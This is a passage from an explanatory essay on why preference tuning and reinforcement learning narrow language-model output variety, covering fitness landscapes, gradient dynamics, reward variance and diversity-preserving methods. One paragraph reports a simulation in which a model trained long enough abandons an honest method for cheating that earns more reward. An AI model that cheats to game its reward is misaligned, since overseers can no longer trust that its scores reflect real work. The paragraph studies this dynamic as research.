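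Some tasks have no shared landscape because people differ. In *One Fish, Two Fish, but Not the Whole Sea* (2025), Sonia Murthy, Tomer Ullman and Jennifer Hu had models simulate groups of people who associate words with colours or judge how similar two concepts are. They compared the differences between simulated individuals with the variation in each individual's own answers. Models tuned on preferences generally showed less of this variety than counterparts with only instruction tuning, and none of the models matched people. This comparison comes close to isolating the effect of preference tuning, and it shows a loss of variety on a task that calls for varied answers.

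*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, October 2026) reports a more controlled experiment. It used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. Each question has two reasonable answers, so the task has two peaks. Each answer reflects one side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side, which gave the training signal only one peak, and then tested the models on new questions.

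The researchers used supervised fine-tuning on these one-sided answers to train a separate copy of Llama 3.1 towards each side of six values. Because they trained towards both sides of each value, the favoured side led on 50% of questions on average before training. After training, it led on all of them. When instructed to answer from each side in turn, the model followed both instructions on 88% of questions before training and on 0.9% afterwards.

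The model could still argue for the untrained side when it wrote freely instead of choosing between two options, though its score for following the instruction fell from 6.28 to 5.12 on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is fully followed. The researchers then trained the model only to recognise which answer matched which view. This raised the share of questions on which it followed both instructions to 95%, but without an instruction the favoured side still led on 90%. A model can therefore regain access to the other peak while keeping a one-sided default.

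RLHF produced a similar shift when the KL penalty was weak, which agrees with the target formula. Here β is the weight of the penalty, whereas the paper uses β for its inverse. The trained side led on 52% of questions at β = 0.2, 69% at β = 0.05 and 90% at β = 0.02.

Dierking and colleagues also simulated disagreement among raters by reversing the preferred side on some of the training questions. With a 75/25 split and β = 0.001, the majority side led on 93% of questions, about the same as with unanimous raters. With a 55/45 split, it led on 70%. Much of this comes from the reward models. Those trained on the 75/25 split scored the majority's side higher on nearly all new questions, so the minority view was largely gone before reinforcement learning began. Those trained on the 55/45 split did so on only about two-thirds. This differs from a small majority on a single question, because the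 reward model learned a general rule from most of the questions and applied it to the rest.

These percentages show how often the trained side was the more probable answer, not how varied repeated answers are. A model that chose the trained side 51% of the time on every question would score 100%. In the RLHF runs, the models also put less than half of their probability on the two permitted answer letters, on average, so the exact figures are uncertain. GPT-4.1 mini, at least, was already a finished chat model before the experiment. The study shows the effect of further one-sided training, but not how much variety ordinary tuning removes.

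As a remedy, Dierking and colleagues add a penalty for departing from a chosen mix of views, q. If p is the mix that ordinary RLHF would produce, the best mix under the new objective is

$$p^*(s)\propto p(s)^{1-a}\,q(s)^{a}$$

Here s is a view, and a rises from 0 to 1 as the new penalty grows stronger. Suppose a model trained with ordinary RLHF would express one of two views 99% of the time, and the developer wants equal shares. At a = 0.5, the model would express the two views about 91% and 9% of the time. The relative probabilities of responses that express the same view stay as ordinary RLHF would set them. In two preliminary tests, an approximate version of the method moved the mix of views on one value closer to its target while training rewarded one side of a different value.

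### How much of the loss is quality control

These results are all compatible with the view that most of the lost variety was not worth keeping, which Thom Lake, Eunsol Choi and Greg Durrett defend in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2025). They compared answers from base and aligned models and found that alignment removes irrelevant and unhelpful material and produces longer answers that combine information from several base-model answers. They found little evidence that useful information was lost.

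Suppose a base model suggests flowers for Mother's Day in one answer, a book in another and a homemade dinner in a third. If the tuned model suggests all three in every answer, its answers are nearly identical, but each user sees more options. A measure that compares whole answers counts this as a loss of variety.

*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* supports the same view, because its preference-tuned models produced more useful variety even though they also produced more duplicates. For example, a base model might tell two different good jokes in ten attempts, while its tuned version tells eight good jokes, of which four are different. The tuned model repeats itself more but still tells twice as many different good jokes. Jain and colleagues likewise report from preliminary experiments with DPO and GRPO that the differences users care about do not necessarily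 collapse.

These arguments don't hold for every task. In hide-and-seek, every valid hiding place is equally good, so tuning had no bad ones to remove, and a player can't combine several hiding places into one choice. Yet DPO made the models much more predictable. Among Olmo 3's answers to format instructions, those that passed the check also became more alike. Quality control and longer answers probably explain much of the loss of variety in advice and factual explanations, where one response can cover several points. They explain less when a user wants one joke, number or name.

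### Models that vary too much

A model can also be more varied than the people it is meant to imitate. In September 2026, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reported both too little and too much variety. The researchers measured the chance that two answers to the same question match, Σp², which is one minus the average originality. They then divided the model's value by the value for people. A ratio of 2 means the model effectively chooses among half as many answers as people do, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied.

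They asked four small instruction-tuned models to answer survey questions as members of particular demographic groups. Three had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92 across three large surveys, while the fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was close to the human level. They then fine-tuned the models on people's actual answers. With more than roughly 3,000 examples, all four models had median ratios within 10% of 1 on every survey.

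Smaller amounts of data could worsen the ratio. On the US General Social Survey, Qwen3.5-2B's ratio rose from 0.99 to 2.22 early in fine-tuning before recovering. Random error can have this effect. Suppose people split evenly between two answers, but small samples lead one model to learn a 70/30 split and another to learn 30/70. The errors cancel on average, but two answers from the same model match 58% of the time, compared with 50% for two people. Other errors increase variety, for instance when a model starts with its probability spread too widely, so fine-tuning has no built-in tendency to reduce variety.

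The researchers also prove a limit on the error. If p is the distribution of human answers, q is the model's and C is the chance of a match, then

$$|C(p)-C(q)|\le\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

A model that learns the human distribution closely must therefore have nearly the right amount of variety. After fine-tuning on all the survey data, the median KL divergence was between 0.012 and 0.045. Divergences at the two ends of that range allow errors of up to 0.11 and 0.21, but the median errors were 0.02 to 0.03.

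This correction comes from imitation rather than preferences. The starting models were also already instruction-tuned, so the study doesn't show how they became too narrow.

On programming tasks before fine-tuning, both Gemma models wrote programs that were more alike in structure than people's accepted solutions, while both Qwen models wrote programs that were more varied. Median ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, and fine-tuning on accepted solutions moved all four models closer to 1. However, the human programs had to solve the problem, while the models' programs only had to be readable as Python. Some of the Qwen models' extra variety may therefore have come from programs that did not work.

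## Where gradient training differs from search on a fitness landscape

Across these studies, the shape of a task's landscape has not reliably predicted how much variety tuning removes. This may be partly because the comparison with evolution is inexact. The landscape model rests on assumptions about what moves, which answers are neighbours and which surface the search climbs, and gradient tuning departs from all of them to some extent.

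### A distribution instead of a population

A population evolves by producing variants of its current members. To move from one peak to another, it usually needs a chain of intermediate forms, and selection works against any that are worse than their parents. Gabora and Firouzi's simulated agents had this problem when they switched between two equally good arm movements.

A language model doesn't need such a chain, because it gives every possible answer some probability. Suppose a model chose both arms up 90% of the time and both arms down 10% of the time. Training could reverse those figures without the model ever raising just one arm, and the average score would stay the same throughout.

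Some evolutionary algorithms also keep a probability distribution instead of a population, draw candidates from it and shift it towards the better ones. In *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms*, Ollivier, Arnold and colleagues (2011) argue that following the natural gradient changes the distribution as little as possible for a given improvement, so the distribution loses little of its initial variety. In a simple experiment with two optima, their method could reach both at once. These algorithms resemble preference tuning more closely than a population of mutating organisms does, and a valley between two good answers need not hinder them.

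When each answer has its own adjustable score and training uses the exact gradient, plain gradient ascent eventually reaches the best answer rather than staying permanently at a lower peak, according to *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2025).

Gradient training can still take a long, indirect path, as when the rare coffee joke at first lost probability to a common one, even though the rare joke had the higher reward. In an example from *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), the best of three answers starts with a probability of 1% and another starts with 5%. The best answer's probability falls before it rises. If those two starting probabilities are swapped, the best answer's probability rises from the start, and the model is close to the optimum after 100 steps.

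Geodesic, a research group that studies how a model's starting point affects reinforcement learning, simulated a choice between doing a task honestly and cheating. The honest method earned an average reward of 0.8, because it sometimes failed, while cheating earned 1.0. When cheating was rare at the start, the model learned the honest method first, then shifted sharply towards cheating if training went on long enough. A model that seems to have settled on a lower peak may therefore be partway to a higher one, so predicting the outcome from the landscape requires knowing how long training lasts.

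### Answers that never appear

In practice, training uses sampled answers and cannot directly reward an answer that is never sampled. For a tuned model, the practical barrier to reaching a good answer is therefore its low probability, whether or not a valley surrounds it. Two good answers with the same tiny probability are equally unlikely to be sampled, even if one differs by a single word from the model's most likely answer and the other has nothing in common with it.

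Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, measured how much this matters for training with verifiable rewards. They tested models on the same questions before and after training, with at least 1,024 attempts per question in the main comparisons, and recorded which questions each model answered correctly at least once. Out of about 3,400 questions, one model with 1.5 billion parameters answered 48 after training that it had never answered correctly before, and failed on 175 that it had.

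Training mainly helped by making the model more likely to give answers it could already reach. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, it raised the success rate on the first attempt from 12% to 96%, but the model could solve every puzzle within 2,048 attempts even before training. On puzzles about counting legs, training raised the success rate from 4% to 28% with one attempt but lowered it from 40% to 30% with 1,024.

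*SAGE* (2026) states a stronger result as a theorem: standard training of this kind cannot give a noticeable probability to a correct answer that the reference model practically never produces. The 48 gained questions make it hard to read this as a strict limit on what a model can learn to solve, but the original model might have solved some of them with more attempts. The developers also periodically replaced the reference model during training, so the theorem's fixed starting point may not apply.

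A tuned model is therefore stuck on a local peak in a different sense from Gabora's expert: its samples no longer include the alternative answers. How often the starting model gives a good answer is more useful for predicting whether training will keep that answer than the depth of the surrounding valley.

Training on example answers can get a model past the barrier, because the examples can come from outside the model. Wu and colleagues trained one base model on the same dataset in two ways, by imitation and by DAPO, a variant of GRPO. With 256 attempts per question, the imitation model solved at least as many questions as the base model on all six mathematics benchmarks, while the DAPO model solved fewer on four. On the Minerva benchmark, the DAPO model did better than the imitation model with one attempt (41% against 36%) but worse with 256 (55% against 67%). But Olmo 3's Think models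 lost most of their variety during imitation training, so imitation can add new answers or remove old ones, depending on the examples.

### What counts as near

Mutation decides which organisms are neighbours in a biological landscape. In a neural network, shared weights do that job. The same weights produce every answer to every prompt, so an update on one answer shifts others too. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, write the effect of a small update on answer y to prompt x as

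$$\Delta\log\pi(y'|x')\approx\eta\,A(x,y)\;\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\cdot\nabla\log\pi(y'|x')$$

Here η is the step size and A is the advantage of the answer that training sampled. The last part measures how much the two answers reinforce each other through the shared weights. Huang and colleagues used this measure to group solutions to one prompt into strategies. But y′ can also answer a different prompt, and a landscape drawn for a single task cannot include such an answer as a neighbour.

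In *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse*, Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) call the effect between related prompts semantic coupling. It could explain how training on a task with one peak reduces variety on a task with many. Suppose a model raises the probabilities of its answers to a power, the same one for every prompt, and rescales them. A higher power makes the most likely answer more likely. On a sum, the right answer has a probability of 60% and four wrong ones have 10% each. Raising the power from 1 to 3 lifts accuracy to 98%, so training on sums will raise the power. On a coffee prompt, the mugging joke has a probability of 40% and three others have 20% each. The same change gives the mugging joke 73% and the others 9% each. Average originality falls from 0.72 to 0.45, even though no rater has compared any jokes and the joke landscape is as rugged as before.

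Real networks have no single dial of this kind, so how far narrowing spreads has to be tested. Fan and colleagues did this with a very small classifier that labels cats and dogs from four numbers. They trained it only on Persian cats, accepting either "Cat" or "Persian" as correct. It ended up giving only one of the two labels, and chance early in training determined which. Its accuracy also fell on Siamese cats, which were not in its training data, and fell faster when the two breeds had more similar descriptions. Larger groups of samples delayed the collapse on Persians but made accuracy on Siamese fall faster. This shows that coupling can spread a collapse, but a classifier with four inputs has far less capacity to keep two cases separate than a language model does.

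Nguyen and colleagues looked for coupling in language models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They saved the base model's answers to training problems, then tracked how updates changed the probability of the correct ones. During training on about 40,000 mathematics problems, updates increasingly lowered those probabilities. First-attempt accuracy rose on every benchmark, but the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts fell in 10 of 12 model-benchmark combinations. The drops tended to be larger where interference was stronger.

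In one of their cases, training spread a method from tasks where it worked well to tasks where it worked badly. A Qwen model could solve problems either by writing code or by reasoning in ordinary language. Ordinary language was more accurate on the training problems, and training made it dominant. The model also gave up code on Minerva, where code had been more accurate. A landscape drawn for Minerva alone would have predicted that code would become dominant there.

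Both teams got better results when they gave easy problems less influence. Fan and colleagues gave more weight to correct answers on hard problems. With this change, their largest model had an average 78.8% chance of success in eight attempts, compared with 77.0% for the best existing method. Nguyen and colleagues trained only on problems where the model's most likely answer was wrong, but they also reversed the KL penalty, so their gains could come from either change.

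None of these experiments tested jokes or stories. The closest evidence comes from the RL-Zero versions of Olmo 3, which kept most of their variety on open-ended tasks. Coupling between distant tasks may therefore be weak, although training also changed those models very little.

### How valleys can return

Shared weights can also bring back the local peaks that disappear when every answer has its own score. Mei and colleagues built small examples with four answers, worth 9, 8, 7 and 6, and a model with only two adjustable numbers, m and n. The table gives each answer's score in two of these examples. As before, a higher score makes an answer more likely.

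| Reward | Score in the first example | Score in the second example |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | −2n | −2n |
| 8 | −m | n |
| 7 | n | −m |
| 6 | 2m | 2m |

In the first example, a model that mostly gives the second-best answer, worth 8, can lower n. This raises the best answer's score without changing the second-best answer's score, so the average reward climbs steadily to 9. In the second example, lowering n raises the best answer's score but also lowers the second-best answer's score. The model has to pass through n = 0, where those two answers are equally likely and at least one of the worse answers is as likely as either. The average reward there is at most 7.7, so it has to fall before it can rise.

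Mei and colleagues started both models mostly giving the answer worth 6. Plain gradient ascent reached 9 in the first example and stayed at 8 in the second. The natural gradient reached 9 in both, but got stuck at 8 in a third example where the plain gradient succeeded. All three examples have the same rewards and differ only in how the answers share parameters, so nobody could have found these valleys by studying the quality of the answers.

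A language model has billions of parameters, which give it many more ways around a valley in the landscape, but it also has vastly more possible answers than parameters. Whether such valleys matter in practice is an open question.

### Three landscapes

The word "landscape" can refer to any of three surfaces here. In the task landscape and the reward landscape, each point is an answer. In the third, each point is one setting of all the model's weights, and the height is the average reward minus any penalty. Gradient ascent climbs only this third surface, which researchers often turn upside down and call the training loss.

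The third can be flat when the other two are steep. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trace this to the variance of the reward, which measures how far apart the scores of a model's own answers tend to be. They prove that the time t needed to raise the average reward by a given amount has a lower limit:

$$t\;\geq\;c\,\Big(\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

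The variance is the starting model's, averaged over the training prompts, and c combines quantities such as answer length and penalty strength. Dividing the variance by 1,000 multiplies the minimum time by ten.

Suppose a model tells four coffee jokes equally often. One reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, and another ranks them in the same order but scores them 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Without a penalty, the plain gradient takes the model along the same path with either set of scores, but 20 times more slowly with the first. If a developer stopped both runs after the same number of steps, the model trained on the first set would have kept more of its variety, and an observer might wrongly conclude that the jokes were equally good.

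The variance also depends on the model. In a needle-in-a-haystack task, one answer earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. A model that finds that answer half the time has a reward variance of 0.25, while a model that finds it once in 10,000 attempts has a variance of about 0.0001. The peak is equally high and sharp for both models, but the second model's training objective is almost flat where training starts. Razin and colleagues prove that, for this reason, the reward model that works best for one language model can be a poor choice for another.

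To test the theory, researchers tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model, using an existing reward model to stand in for true quality. One reward ranked every pair of answers correctly but gave them scores that were close together. It raised true quality more slowly than reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the model's own answers correctly. Across the handful of rewards tested, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true quality after one pass through the training prompts. The less accurate rewards lost this advantage with longer training, because the true quality they produced levelled off sooner and could fall.

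Razin and colleagues did not measure variety, but their result affects how to interpret studies that did. A tuned model's outputs may stay varied because the task has many peaks or because training barely changed the model. Checking how much the reward rose helps distinguish these explanations. GRPO complicates this check because it can turn tiny differences in score into full-sized updates.

### Peaks in many dimensions

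Biologists also have reservations about drawing fitness landscapes as peaks and valleys. Østman, Hintze and Adami (2010), in *Critical properties of complex fitness landscapes*, point out that high-dimensional spaces are hard to picture and that natural landscapes rarely stay fixed. They used Kauffman's model to compute the fitness of every genotype in landscapes with 20 genes. In one moderately rugged landscape, 679 of about a million genotypes were peaks. High peaks tended to lie near other high peaks, and many were only two mutations apart. A population that tolerated one harmful mutation for a while could therefore reach another peak, so even in biology, populations may be less easily trapped on local peaks than a drawing suggests.

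Texts are even harder to picture. A genotype in that model has 20 neighbours, while a 20-token joke from a vocabulary of 100,000 has about two million that differ by a single token. Some will be the same joke with a synonym, and most will be nonsense. A sketch with three hills can't show whether two good jokes are connected.

### Keeping a place for each kind of answer

The comparison with evolution can still suggest useful methods. Quality-diversity search, a branch of evolutionary computing, looks for many different good solutions instead of a single best one. Its best-known algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. The user picks features that matter, such as a joke's subject and form, and divides their possible values into cells. The algorithm randomly changes existing solutions and assigns each result to the cell that fits its features. A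 new solution replaces the one already in its cell only if it is better.

If MAP-Elites sorts jokes by topic, a gap-year joke competes only with other gap-year jokes, and a brilliant joke about mugging can't displace it. In ordinary tuning, all the jokes share a fixed total of probability, so raising one joke's probability lowers the probability of others. The drawbacks of MAP-Elites are that someone has to choose the features and that each cell keeps its best joke even when that joke is poor.

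*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes an attempt to give one language model several such places. During training, the model answers each prompt six times, under instructions that differ only in a number, from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". The reward for answer i is

$$R_i=\lambda_q\,q_i+\lambda_d\,g_i\,\min_{j\neq i}d(y_i,y_j)+\text{penalties}$$

Here q is a quality reward and d is the distance in meaning to another role's answer. The factor g is 1 if the answer meets a quality standard and 0 otherwise, and the two λs weight quality and variety. The penalties discourage padding, switching language and bad formatting. If five roles tell the mugging joke and the sixth tells a decent depresso joke, only the sixth gets much reward for being different. If a second role also tells the depresso joke, both lose that bonus. So the reward landscape changes with the other roles' answers.

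The quality threshold is based on the scores of five answers that the starting model gave to the same prompt. It equals their lowest score plus a fraction of the gap between the average and the best, so it may be fairly low. It still matters a great deal, since accuracy under the role instructions collapsed when the researchers rewarded variety alone.

After training with the full reward, and with written reasoning switched off, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model named 40 different shades of blue in 100 answers, up from 18. On open-ended requests held back from training, the distance in meaning between answers rose from 0.13 to 0.48. Average accuracy on seven general benchmarks also rose, from 63% to 73%, when the researchers left out the role instruction and asked for a single answer. The trained model's answers were 77% further apart than those of the untrained model when it was given the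 roles.

The gains were uneven. On a task of generating ideas for scientific papers, variety barely changed and quality fell slightly. With written reasoning switched on, variety on NoveltyBench tripled, but the quality score dropped from 4.9 to 3.4. The starting model had already been through post-training, so the experiment shows that training can restore variety, but not whether the same reward would have prevented the original loss.

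The six roles are also less separate than the cells of MAP-Elites, because they share one set of weights and learn only from the model's own samples. According to the paper, the starting model limits how much variety the method can reach. When asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. The six roles named six different books, but four had similar titles: *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*.
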